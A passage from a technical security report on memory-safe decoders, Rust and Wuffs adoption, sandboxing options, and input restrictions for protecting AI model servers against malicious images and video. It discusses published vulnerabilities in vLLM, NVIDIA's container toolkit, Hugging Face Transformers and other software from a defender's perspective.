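A vulnerability in Brotli, Google's data-compression library, allows an unusually direct comparison between C and a memory-safe language. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* explains that when the C decoder receives certain malformed data, it requests more data instead of reporting an error. It keeps adding the incoming bytes to a buffer that holds only eight.

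The security company Imperva used this to run code on an unpatched build of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. The Go versions of Brotli are also affected, but their built-in checks prevent the write outside the buffer, so the worst result is a crash.

Google's developers wrote the fix in February 2026 but didn't release it until October, because at first nobody recognised it as a security fix. During those eight months, servers using the C version were exposed to a possible takeover, while those using Go were exposed only to an outage. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* lists Pillow among the packages that include their own copy of the C decoder. Pillow probably needs Brotli only for compressed fonts, so an uploaded picture may not reach the faulty code.

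### How Wuffs avoids run-time checks

A bounds check takes very little time, but a decoder may need one for every pixel. At one nanosecond each, the checks add a millisecond to decoding a one-megapixel picture. Compilers for Rust and Go can remove many unnecessary checks, but not always all of them. Google designed the Wuffs language so that its compiler does all bounds checking before the program runs.

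Suppose a lookup table has 256 entries and the decoder uses a one-byte number to choose an entry. A byte cannot exceed 255, so every access is safe and the program needs no check. If the number has two bytes, it can be as high as 65,535, and the Wuffs compiler rejects the program until the programmer adds a test that rules out values above 255. That test takes time as well, but the programmer can place it outside the innermost loop and decide what happens if it fails.

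Google's Wuffs compiler would reject a decoder that had no code to handle the oversized brightness data. A Rust decoder can compile without such code and panic when it receives the file. The Wuffs compiler also rules out integer overflows at compile time.

Wuffs prevents use after free because, as Google describes it, a decoder cannot store pointers to memory that the program requested while running. The calling program has to provide the buffer each time and release it afterwards. This makes Wuffs less convenient to use, since decoding a picture takes several calls.

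The Wuffs compiler produces C code, which other projects can use without installing the Wuffs tools. However, the calling program must still give the correct length for each buffer. A false length would undermine the compiler's proof, much as one defeated Go's checks in Ollama.

### Android's figures

Android provides the largest published comparison of Rust with C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, the lowest share so far. Across the industry, the share is usually about 70%. The data cover code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including open-source code from outside Google.

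A share can fall simply because other kinds of bug become more common, so the number of bugs per line of code is more useful. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability:

- Rust: 1 ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines
- C and C++, historically: about 1,000 per million lines

Google describes this as a reduction of more than a thousandfold, although the two figures differ by a factor of 5,000. A rate based on one bug is very uncertain, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would still be about 1.1 per million lines, or 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

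The difference in age weakens the comparison more, because researchers have had far longer to find bugs in Android's C and C++ than in its Rust. The older code may also do riskier work. These differences make the exact ratio doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for all of Rust's advantage. If 99 more bugs like the first were still hidden in the Rust code, its density would be 20 per million lines, still fifty times lower than that of the C and C++.

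Rust also seems to have made Google's developers more productive. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and code review took 25% less time for Rust. Many of the engineers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may have chosen Rust for easier tasks.

Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust and left much of the old C and C++ in place. This works well if most vulnerabilities are in recent code. It would help less with FFmpeg, where AI systems have found some very old bugs.

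### Rust decoders in browsers and on the desktop

Browsers have a similar problem to model servers because they routinely decode images from untrusted sources. Bartoli (2026), in *Beyond Images*, explains why Microsoft's Edge security team began its Rust work with image decoders. A decoder has few connections to the rest of a browser, and many sample files and fuzzing tools are available for testing a replacement.

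Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, has used a Rust PNG decoder by default since version 139, released in August 2025. According to *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026), the change could go ahead only if it did not worsen speed, compatibility or security. The decoder's developers had already tested it on tens of thousands of real images, including many that broke the PNG standard. They still had to change how it reported some errors and add a way to show partly downloaded images.

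Antipov (2026) reports in *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых* that Microsoft replaced the BMP decoder next, in about six months, much less time than the early work on PNG had taken. The team reused the connections to Chromium and many of the tests. It also removed an old feature, useful mainly for printers, that let a BMP file contain a complete PNG or JPEG. In July 2026, replacements for ICO and JPEG were in preparation, and WebP and JPEG 2000 were planned for later. Chromium's GIF decoder is written in Wuffs.

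Browser developers insisted on a safe decoder before adopting JPEG XL, a newer image format. According to Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*, the original decoder had 100,000 lines of C++, and Mozilla worried about adding so much code exposed to attack to Firefox. It promised to support the format if Google's researchers wrote a good decoder in Rust, and they wrote jxl-rs. ilSoftware.it's *Chrome adotta JPEG XL* reports that Chrome 155 also uses jxl-rs. Google says fuzzing and AI-assisted code review have found no memory-safety bugs in the decoder's history.

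Since September 2025, the old image-loading library in GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, has passed pictures to a newer library that decodes most formats in Rust. This moved most GNOME apps to the Rust decoders without their developers changing anything.

AI could reduce the work of rewriting decoders. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google used AI to translate giflib, a GIF library, from C to Rust. Google tested the translation with differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The Rust version was as fast as the C version, but the AI's work still needed human supervision.

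These deployments are good evidence that Rust decoders can be fast and compatible enough for billions of users. They are weaker evidence that switching to Rust improves security, since none comes with a count of image vulnerabilities before and after the switch.

### Decoding speed

Memory safety no longer seems to slow PNG decoding. The developers of image-png, the decoder in Chromium, compared six decoders on 2,848 images from a third-party collection. The table gives each decoder's speed in megapixels per second, as a geometric mean to limit the effect of a few unusual images.

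| Decoder | Language | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | Apple M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-png | Rust | 340 | 311 |
| zune-png | Rust | 313 | 254 |
| Wuffs | Wuffs | 291 | 247 |
| spng | C | 233 | 159 |
| libpng | C | 180 | 178 |
| stb_image | C | 175 | 163 |

On the AMD processor, image-png was almost 1.9 times as fast as libpng. A 1,920-by-1,080-pixel picture would take about 6 milliseconds to decode instead of 11.5. The developers were testing their own product, but Chromium's speed requirement makes the result more believable. Wuffs was already 1.5 to 2.75 times as fast as libpng in tests Tao published in 2021.

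The claims for WebP are newer and less well tested. Halide Compression's *Introducing wpd* (2026) presents a Rust decoder that, on one processor thread, ran 1.19 times as fast as libwebp on lossy pictures and 2.74 times as fast on lossless ones. The decoder includes hand-written assembly code, which Rust can't check. Users can leave this code out, but the decoder would probably be slower.

These gains probably don't come from Rust itself. Chromium's new BMP decoder takes 20 to 50% less time than the old one, and its developers credit simpler modern libraries and the removal of old code. The developer of Blend2D, a C++ graphics library, claims to have written a PNG decoder faster than the available alternatives in any language, and argues that the main difficulty is PNG's compression method. Whatever the cause, the safe decoders are already fast enough for a model server.

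### Unsafe code and the CrabbyAVIF bug

Rust's guarantees don't fully cover unsafe code. Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer can use raw pointers that the compiler doesn't check. This is sometimes necessary, for example to control hardware or call a C library. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

The one potential vulnerability that Google counted was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust decoder for the AVIF image format. An overflow in the decoder's unsafe code could have led to remote code execution, according to The Hacker News (2025). The bug had a severity score of 8.1. Google assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-48530 and fixed it in Android's August 2025 security update. Google calls the case a near miss because the faulty code never reached a public release.

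Google also says nobody could have exploited the bug on a device with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator (the code that assigns heap memory to programs). Scudo places guard pages, which no program may access, on both sides of large buffers. The CrabbyAVIF overflow wrote consecutive bytes past the end of its buffer, so it would have reached a guard page and crashed the program.

That explanation is convincing for devices with Scudo, but some Android manufacturers don't use Scudo. On their devices, the same bug might have been exploitable if the code had been released.

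Unsafe Rust still seems less dangerous than C, despite this case. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, of which about 200,000 (4%) are unsafe. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much unsafe code would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, and Google has found one. Reviewers look at unsafe blocks more closely, and Rust still applies most of its checks inside them.

A decoder can also depend on other people's unsafe code. According to docs.rs' *PNG Decoder/Encoder*, image-png contains no unsafe code, but like almost every Rust program, it uses Rust's standard library, which contains a lot of it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find several memory-safety bugs in that library. A program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them.

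The bugs occurred because unsafe code made wrong assumptions about other code, such as that another part of the program would not panic or that a programmer using the library had written a function correctly. A malformed picture alone probably couldn't create these conditions in a well-tested decoder. But the findings mean that the label "no unsafe code" covers only the library itself, not the code it depends on.

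### Hardening the existing C and C++

Scudo would also have protected a C program from an overflow like the one in CrabbyAVIF. Operators who can't replace a decoder can often make its bugs harder to exploit, usually for much less money than a rewrite would cost. There are three main methods:

- **Bounds-checked libraries.** A C++ compiler can add checks to standard containers such as vectors. This requires recompiling the program, and it doesn't protect code that uses plain pointers.
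- **Hardened allocators.** An allocator such as Scudo can place guard pages around buffers and detect some cases of use after free. On Linux an operator can often replace the allocator without recompiling the program.
- **Control-flow integrity (CFI).** The compiler adds a check before each call through a function pointer, to confirm that the pointer leads to a permitted routine. This also requires recompiling the program.

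None of these would reliably have prevented the overflow in vLLM. Checked C++ containers wouldn't have helped, because FFmpeg is written in C and uses plain pointers. Guard pages could have stopped the overflow from a large picture but perhaps not from a small one. For a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the colour buffer is 518,400 bytes, which an allocator might well treat as large. But the attacker chooses the size of the picture, and the colour buffer in the advisory's example is only 2,400 bytes.

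CFI would not have prevented the overflow, but it might have stopped the next step. The attack changed a function pointer to point to a routine in the C library, and a strict check would probably have rejected that destination. The attacker could then have looked for a data-only attack, which changes values other than function pointers, such as the name of a file the program will open later. Mergendahl and colleagues also cite research showing that real CFI systems are often less strict than the ideal.

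Vander Stoep argues that Google's long reliance on such protections was expensive and still gave too little assurance. That is a reasonable complaint from a company that can afford to write its own decoders. The operator of a small model server isn't going to rewrite FFmpeg, but might be able to replace the allocator in an afternoon. For PNG, the operator can use a memory-safe decoder that already exists.

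### Mixing Rust with C

A server that adopts one Rust decoder will still have a lot of C and C++ in the same process. Mergendahl and colleagues show that this mixture can be weaker than either part alone. Suppose the C code has CFI and the Rust code has no unsafe blocks:

1. The attacker uses an overflow in the C code to change a function pointer that belongs to the Rust code.
2. CFI doesn't prevent this, because it checks pointers only when C code calls through them.
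3. The Rust code later calls through the changed pointer. It makes no check, because Rust's rules assume that nothing could have corrupted the pointer.

C code with perfect CFI would have blocked the final call, and Rust alone would have prevented the overflow. The researchers conclude that introducing a safe language gradually can harm security if developers aren't careful. They studied Firefox, which combines some Rust with a large amount of C and C++, to see how common the conditions needed for such an attack were.

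The argument is sound, but it applies only where CFI or a similar defence protects the C code. Without CFI, the attacker could change a function pointer in the C code and wouldn't need the Rust code. Many Python packages with C libraries probably lack such a defence. For them, replacing a C decoder with a Rust one removes bugs and takes away little protection. A company that has built its server with CFI should use a compiler setting that adds the same check to the Rust code.

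Google argues that a program combining Wuffs with an unsafe language is safer than one written entirely in the unsafe language, though it is not memory-safe as a whole. The benefit is greatest if only the Wuffs code handles untrusted data. A model server that decodes PNG files in Rust but passes every other format to the old libraries gets little of that benefit, because the attacker can send another format.

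### Video and GPU code

Video is the largest gap in memory-safe decoding. FFmpeg supports hundreds of codecs, and no decoder written in a memory-safe language comes close to replacing it. A new video decoder also needs years of testing against real files, and much of its speed usually comes from hand-written assembly code.

Some image formats have the same problem. An AVIF picture is essentially a frame of AV1 video in a container, so a program may read the container in safe Rust and then pass the compressed pixels to a C decoder. JPEG 2000, the format used in the vLLM attack, was still only on the list of later plans for Chromium in July 2026.

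Android's media code also remains dangerous, even though the platform has millions of lines of Rust. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) describes CVE-2026-0006, a critical flaw associated with Android's media codecs that could allow remote code execution without any action by the user, though it may not have been a memory bug.

GPU code has to be made safe separately. Programmers usually write it in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, which doesn't normally check bounds. A Rust server that calls nvJPEG2000 still runs NVIDIA's code on the attacker's file, so the bugs that Talos found would be just as dangerous. Google is working with Arm and Collabora, a software company, on a Rust GPU driver for Android. The new driver may be safer, but it won't check the programs that run on the GPU.

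### Attacks that need no memory bug

Python is a memory-safe language, but inference servers written in it have still had a series of serious vulnerabilities. These servers sent data between processes in the pickle format, which can contain code, so anyone who could connect to the right port could take over the server without corrupting its memory.

The security company Oligo traced the pattern, which it named ShadowMQ, to Meta's Llama software. Meta fixed its version in October 2024. According to The Hacker News, Oligo then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server. Some developers had copied it directly. According to a comment in SGLang's file, it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

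NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions of the flaw by November 2025. SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had none. vLLM's flaw, which had a severity score of 8.0, remained in its old V0 engine. Developers can fix this kind of bug by using a data format that can't contain code and requiring a login for connections between machines.

CVE-2026-4372 is a similar failure in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and running models. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* explains that an attacker could hide malicious code in a model's configuration file. The code ran when someone loaded the model, even if they had turned off the setting that allows code supplied with a model to run.

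The bug affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the "kernels" package was also installed. People downloaded these versions about 232 million times in six months, but many of the installations may have lacked that package. Hugging Face fixed the bug in version 5.3.0. A Rust image decoder would not have prevented the attack, because it came through the model.

An attacker can use an image to take over a server without corrupting its memory. XBOW, a security company, found that it could run commands on Microsoft's image-processing servers by submitting an SVG file to Bing's image search. An SVG file describes a picture in text and can refer to other files. The Hacker News' *Bing Images Flaws Let Crafted SVGs Run Commands as SYSTEM* (2026) explains that the conversion software passed one of these references to a command shell, which treated it as a command.

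XBOW's commands ran with the highest privileges on Windows and Linux machines, and the attack required no login. Microsoft rated the two vulnerabilities 9.8 and fixed them before publishing its advisories in March 2026. The attack was as useful to an attacker as a heap overflow in a decoder, and probably more reliable because there was no address to guess. A Rust program that passed the same text to a shell would have been equally vulnerable.

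### What a Python model server can adopt today

No memory-safe library can yet replace everything that Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg do for a Python server. An operator can replace the decoders for a few common formats, though this takes some programming. Python can call Rust through a small compiled wrapper, and a similar wrapper works for the C code that Wuffs generates.

| Format | Safe option | How well tested | Main difficulty |
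|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | image-png, in Rust | Chromium's default since August 2025 | Needs a Python wrapper |
| GIF | Wuffs | In use in Chromium | Decoding takes several calls |
| JPEG | Rust's general image library | Less proven in browsers than PNG | Pixel values may differ slightly |
| WebP | image-webp or wpd, in Rust | wpd appeared only in October 2026 | Pillow expects libwebp |
| JPEG XL | jxl-rs, in Rust | Used in Chrome 155 | Few users upload this format |
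| Video | None comparable to FFmpeg | Not applicable | Years of development and testing |

PNG is the easiest format to start with. Its compression is lossless, so the new decoder should produce exactly the same pixels as the old one, and the operator can check this on a large set of files. JPEG decoders can round values slightly differently. The effect on a model's answers is probably tiny, but it is worth measuring before switching decoders on a commercial service.

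wpd has a C interface, which should make it easier to connect to existing software. Pillow's standard package includes its own copy of libwebp, however, so the operator would have to change Pillow's code and build the package again. Calling wpd separately for WebP files might be simpler. GNOME's image library already has a Python interface and uses Rust for most formats on recent Linux systems, but it brings in desktop software that a server doesn't otherwise need.

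A server whose front end is already in Rust, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, could call the Rust libraries directly. vLLM would need a new image loader that sends PNG and JPEG files to the safe decoders and rejects formats it doesn't recognise. If it fell back on Pillow for those formats, an attacker could still reach the PSD reader by uploading a Photoshop file.

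## Isolating decoders and narrowing what they accept

A model server that accepts video will probably have to run C code on strangers' files for years, because no memory-safe library can yet replace FFmpeg. The operator can still run that code where a takeover would do little harm. Browser developers have long done this, and Google's Chromium project has a rule for deciding when it is necessary.

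Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows programmers to combine at most two of the following:

- untrustworthy input
- an unsafe language
- high privilege

The rule in *Chromium Docs* dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025). Input is untrustworthy if it comes from a stranger or has a complicated format, and an uploaded JPEG meets both conditions. The unsafe languages include C, C++ and assembly. Privilege is relative, but a process that runs under a person's own account has a lot, because it can access everything that person can.

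vLLM's API server breaks the rule in a standard installation. It runs C libraries on strangers' pictures, in a process that can usually open the weight files and read the storage keys. The Python code around those libraries doesn't change this. Android has a Java class for loading pictures that is only a wrapper around C++ code, and Chromium therefore doesn't count it as memory-safe. Pillow is a wrapper in the same sense.

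To comply, a programmer has to give up untrusted input, an unsafe language or privilege. A model server has to accept untrusted input because it processes strangers' pictures. Its programmer can instead write the decoder in Rust to avoid the unsafe language, or run it in a sandbox to remove the privilege. Chromium uses both methods. On Android, where starting a new process uses a lot of resources, it has a GIF decoder written in Java.

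Chromium's developers had good reason to focus on memory, since only about 5 of the project's 130 public critical bugs in March 2019 were not obviously memory corruption. That count doesn't measure how much the rule has helped. The developers admit that some of their own code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default.

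Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the rule to AI models. The software around a model often includes helper functions that parse images, audio or video, which must run in a sandbox. Developers can either sandbox the whole model or convert the media to a simple format before it reaches the model's process. Splitting text into tokens doesn't count as complicated parsing.

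For a server with secret weights, only the conversion works, because an attacker who hijacked a decoder in the same sandbox as the weights could read them. Chrome runs its models on the user's own computer, where Chromium accepts that the user can read the weights.

### A decoder that returns only pixels

In Chromium's example, a process with few privileges decodes a PNG file into raw pixels, and a more privileged process reads only those pixels. Raw pixels are much safer to receive than a PNG because there is almost nothing to parse. Every byte is a valid colour value, so the receiver mainly has to check the number of bytes.

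A model server could use the same idea:

1. The API server receives or downloads the file but doesn't parse it.
2. It sends the compressed bytes through a pipe, a simple one-way channel, to a decoding process. This process has no network connection, weights, credentials or GPU.
3. The decoding process decodes the picture, resizes it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and sends the RGB values back through another pipe.
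4. The API server accepts exactly 3,145,728 bytes. If it receives any other number, or has to wait more than a few seconds, it rejects the picture and kills the decoding process.

The expected length comes from the dimensions:

1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 bytes

The API server can allocate this buffer before the decoder opens the file. Most of the overflows in image libraries happened because a value in the file affected the size of a buffer or the amount of data written to it. Here, the file affects neither on the receiving side.

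When a model accepts pictures of different shapes, the decoder also has to return a width and a height. The API server should check both against a maximum before multiplying them. With a maximum of 4,096, the largest picture takes 50,331,648 bytes, far too little to overflow a 32-bit number. For video, the operator can also fix the number of frames. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 32 frames take 100,663,296 bytes.

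The receiving code still has to be correct, which is harder than it looks. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe the many mistakes they made when sandboxing Firefox's media libraries. Two of these would be easy to repeat in a model server.

A double fetch can happen when the decoder and the API server share memory to save time. Suppose the decoder writes the length 3,145,728 into shared memory and the API server checks it. A hijacked decoder then changes the length to 6,000,000, and the API server reads it again when it copies the pixels. The copy runs 2,854,272 bytes past the end of the buffer. To prevent this, the API server should copy the length into its own memory once, then check and use only that copy. Sending the pixels through a pipe also avoids the problem.

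The other mistake is to pass the decoder a pointer from the main program. The decoder needs only the file's bytes, and an attacker who hijacked it could use the pointer to work out where the main program's code is in memory, much as vLLM's error message revealed an address to users.

### What a hijacked decoder can still do

Suppose an attacker sends this server the malformed video from the vLLM attack. FFmpeg overflows its colour buffer as before, and the attacker takes over the process. But the process can only send back pixels. There are no weight files or storage keys for it to read, and it can't connect to the internet or to other machines.

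An attacker gains very little by making a decoder return false pixels for their own picture, since they could have uploaded any picture in the first place. Narayan and colleagues similarly argue that a hijacked image library in a browser sandbox can at worst change how images look.

The risk to other customers' pictures is a bigger concern. If one process decodes files for many customers, a hijacked decoder can keep copies of their pictures. It has no network connection, but it could return another customer's scanned passport as the pixels for the attacker's next upload, and the attacker could then ask the model to transcribe it. It could also swap two customers' pictures, so that the model answers questions about the wrong document.

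The cleanest solution is to use a new process for every request. Narayan and colleagues found that a separate sandbox for every image added too much overhead in Firefox, so images of the same type from the same website shared one. But a web page can contain dozens of small images, while a chat request usually has only a few, so the overhead should be less of a problem on a model server, particularly if it starts the processes in advance. An operator who can't run one process per request can at least use separate processes for different customers.

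An attacker who controls the decoder can also attack the operating system. The decoder still relies on the kernel, the core of the system, for memory and for reading and writing. A bug in one of those kernel functions may let the attacker take over the whole machine, including any weights on it. The attacker might also use side channels such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors guess what to do next and which Narayan and colleagues did not design against.

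Running the decoders on machines without GPUs or weights helps with both problems. An attacker who took over the kernel of such a machine would still have a foothold in the operator's network, so the limit on the cluster's total outbound traffic is still useful.

### Sandboxing tools

Isolation tools differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a hijacked decoder can reach. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. A seccomp filter, a standard Linux feature, restricts a program to a list of permitted calls. A decoder that uses pipes needs very few, mostly for reading, writing and managing memory. The host's kernel still carries out the permitted calls, so a bug in one of them can be enough for an attacker to escape. The list also needs updating when a new version of a library uses a call that the old one didn't.

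A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug can expose everything on the host. A container with no network access and a strict seccomp filter is a reasonable minimum for a decoder.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, intercepts the program's system calls and answers them, while a separate process called the Gofer provides access to files. The Sentry sometimes has to call the host's kernel, but it never passes the program's calls straight through.

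In *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021), Tan and He measured how much gVisor slows system calls. Both are engineers at the payments company Ant Group and contribute to gVisor. A very simple system call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 830 under gVisor with KVM, which uses the processor's virtualisation features, and 6,249 under gVisor with ptrace, an older method. Ordinary Linux took 236 nanoseconds when it used a common protection against processor flaws, so the gap is smaller on machines with that protection.

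Decoding should suffer less than most work, because it consists mainly of arithmetic and memory access. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, neither costs extra in the sandbox. If a decoder makes 100 system calls per picture, KVM adds

100 × (830 − 62) = 76,800 nanoseconds

or about 0.08 milliseconds. The C library libpng needs about 11.5 milliseconds for a PNG of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so the picture would take 0.7% longer. With ptrace it would take about 5% longer. The figure of 100 calls is only an assumption, and the timings come from different processors, but the cost would have to be many times higher to matter.

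Ant saw similar overhead in production, below 1% for 70% of its applications and below 3% for another 25%. Tan and He reached these figures after much tuning, so other operators may see higher overhead at first.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few virtual devices. To reach the host, an attacker normally needs a bug in the virtualisation software as well as the one in the decoder. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* uses both gVisor and microVMs to protect its customers' machines from untrusted code. A microVM takes extra memory and start-up time. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* lists the work involved, including setting up virtual hardware and booting a second kernel. An operator can hide the delay by keeping some microVMs ready.

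WebAssembly can isolate a decoder without a separate process. Programmers compile the C library to WebAssembly, an instruction format designed for browsers, and then compile the result to machine code. The decoder runs inside the main program but can access only its own region of memory. Its pointers are 32-bit offsets from the start of that region, so they can't refer to the rest of the program. The 7,200 extra bytes in the vLLM attack would overwrite only FFmpeg's own data.

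Narayan and colleagues built the RLBox framework to manage the boundary between the sandbox and the rest of the program. It uses C++'s type system to track values that come from the sandbox, adds checks where it can, and causes a compile error wherever the programmer still has to write a check.

Firefox 95 runs some libraries in sandboxes inside its main process. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) explains that moving a library into its own process usually requires a slow rewrite, and that every process takes up a fixed amount of memory. In the researchers' tests on six media and compression libraries, sandboxes inside the main process slowed page loads by 3% and increased memory use by 25%, compared with 13% and 18% for separate processes.

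Those tests used Native Client, an older Google technology that WebAssembly has since replaced. Loading a page also involves much more than decoding, so the libraries themselves probably slowed down more than 3%. When the researchers sandboxed a text-formatting library in the Apache web server, the server handled 27% fewer requests per second.

| Tool | What separates the decoder from the host | How an attacker might escape | Main cost |
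|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp filter | A list of permitted system calls | A kernel bug in a permitted call | Keeping the list up to date |
| Container | A separate view of files and network | A kernel bug, or a flaw in the software that starts the container | Little extra computing time |
| gVisor | A second kernel | A bug in gVisor, or the same kind of start-up flaw | Under 3% for 95% of Ant's applications |
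| MicroVM | A separate kernel and virtual hardware | A bug in the virtualisation software | Memory and start-up time |
| WebAssembly with RLBox | A closed region of memory | A missing check on data from the sandbox | 3% slower pages and 25% more memory in Firefox's tests |

For a Python server, a separate process is usually more practical than WebAssembly. Using WebAssembly would mean recompiling Pillow's libraries and FFmpeg, and FFmpeg would lose the hand-written assembly that makes it fast.

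### Two escapes through NVIDIA's container software

A container can't normally use a GPU, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the GPU's devices and driver files to the container as it starts. The toolkit has to do this from the host, with high privileges, before all of the container's protections are in place, and this led to two serious vulnerabilities.

In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked some file paths inside the container and used them a little later. A malicious container image could change what those paths referred to in between. This flaw, the file equivalent of a double fetch, could make the toolkit mount the host's files in the container. Wiz showed that this led to control of the whole host.

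The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists versions up to 1.16.1 as affected. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 completed the fix.

CVE-2025-23266 was simpler. A privileged set-up program on the host accepted settings from the container image, which an attacker could use to run code as root there. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025. Three days later, CISA recorded no known exploitation in the CVE entry (MITRE, 2025).

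Neither escape involved memory corruption, so a toolkit written in Rust could have had the same flaws. Both required control of the container image, which an attacker who uploads a video doesn't normally have. The danger was greatest at cloud companies that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. There, a malicious customer could have stolen another customer's model without attacking a decoder. Wiz found several vulnerable providers after discovering CVE-2024-0132, and in some cases it could have taken over an entire cluster shared by many customers.

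Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers, and recommends adding a stronger barrier such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, but two full escapes from the same toolkit in under a year are good evidence for its advice.

gVisor did not fully prevent the problem either. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could bring the host's files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step to a full takeover needed adjustments on some Linux distributions.

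### Why GPU access weakens a sandbox

gVisor is designed to protect the host's kernel from untrusted programs, according to its *Security Model*. A GPU makes this harder because its driver runs in that kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a proxy that passes the program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. A hijacked program can therefore send requests to large, complicated privileged code. The original proposal, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware already provide.

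GPU software can be isolated better, but this can slow it down. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) moved low-level GPU driver code out of the kernel and into isolated parts with fewer privileges. With ordinary separate processes, the worst slowdown for computing tasks was 48.2%. With CHERI, a processor design whose pointers carry limits on the memory they can access, the average slowdown was 6% and the worst was 36.6%, but standard servers don't have CHERI processors.

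If the decoding process runs without a GPU, its container doesn't need NVIDIA's toolkit, so neither of the two escapes applies to it, and a hijacked decoder can't reach the GPU driver. The operator has to give up GPU decoding, which matters for a service that processes a lot of video. Such a service could instead decode on a separate machine whose GPU never holds the weights. The driver is still exposed there, but taking over that machine doesn't give the attacker the model.

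### Cheaper restrictions and what they block

gVisor's *Production guide* recommends reducing what outsiders can reach before adding a sandbox. On a model server, this often takes only a change of settings or a few lines of code.

| Measure | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a few formats | Bugs in rarely used code, such as Pillow's PSD reader | Bugs in the permitted formats |
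| Limit pixels, frames and duration | Decompression bombs | Overflows caused by small files |
| Don't download from users' links | Requests to internal services | Malicious files inside the request |
| Require a login on every route | Anonymous attackers | Malicious customers and stolen keys |
| Send fixed error messages | Leaked memory addresses | The overflow itself |
| Update bundled codecs quickly | Published vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities that only the attacker knows |

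Allowing only MP4 files may not stop an attacker from using an obscure codec inside one. A build of FFmpeg with only the two or three codecs that customers use is much safer. The attack on vLLM would have failed if OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg had been built without JPEG 2000.

Size limits work best when they restrict the memory the decoded data will use, because an attacker can falsify the other numbers. vLLM limits decoded audio to 600 seconds by default, calculating the duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file. Suppose a file has 600 million samples and a false sample rate of one million per second. The calculated duration is exactly 600 seconds, which is within the limit, but the decoded audio needs 2.4 GB at four bytes per sample. vLLM therefore also limits the size of the decoded audio to 256 MiB (about 268 MB).

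Some vLLM servers also let users send embeddings instead of a picture. An embedding in a compact format can declare its own shape, so a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now calculates the embedding's full size before expanding it and, by default, rejects anything above 2 GiB.

Accepting links is risky even when the linked file is harmless. OSV describes CVE-2025-6242, in which vLLM fetched any address a user supplied, including those inside the operator's own network. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.0 until 0.11.0, according to Luxembourg's computer security centre, CIRCL (2025). The fix was the optional list of approved domains.

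Even an approved website can redirect the server to a forbidden address. vLLM's operators can turn redirects off, while Dynamo checks every redirect against its rules, according to NVIDIA's *Multimodal Model Serving*. Not fetching files at all is simpler, but users then have to include the file in the request. Base64 encoding makes the file a third larger, so a 3 MB photograph becomes 4 MB.

A login makes attacks easier to trace, but it has to cover every way into the server. vLLM's API key protects only URL paths that start with certain prefixes, so it may not cover routes added by plug-ins. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, a separate channel for other programs, has no login. A proxy that forwards only a short list of routes closes the gaps in the web interface, but the gRPC port needs a firewall.

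Several of these measures would each have stopped the published attack on vLLM. All the measures together would do much less against an attacker who has a customer account and knows of an undisclosed bug in a JPEG library, which is the reason to isolate the decoder as well.

### What vLLM and NVIDIA offer

vLLM's security guide covers download limits, approved domains, firewalls and proxies in detail, but it doesn't recommend isolating the decoder. The software already contains much of what an operator would need to do so. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a way to run the preprocessing, including that for images, on a machine without a GPU. The engine then receives input that is ready for the model. An operator can start such a server with vLLM's "launch render" command.

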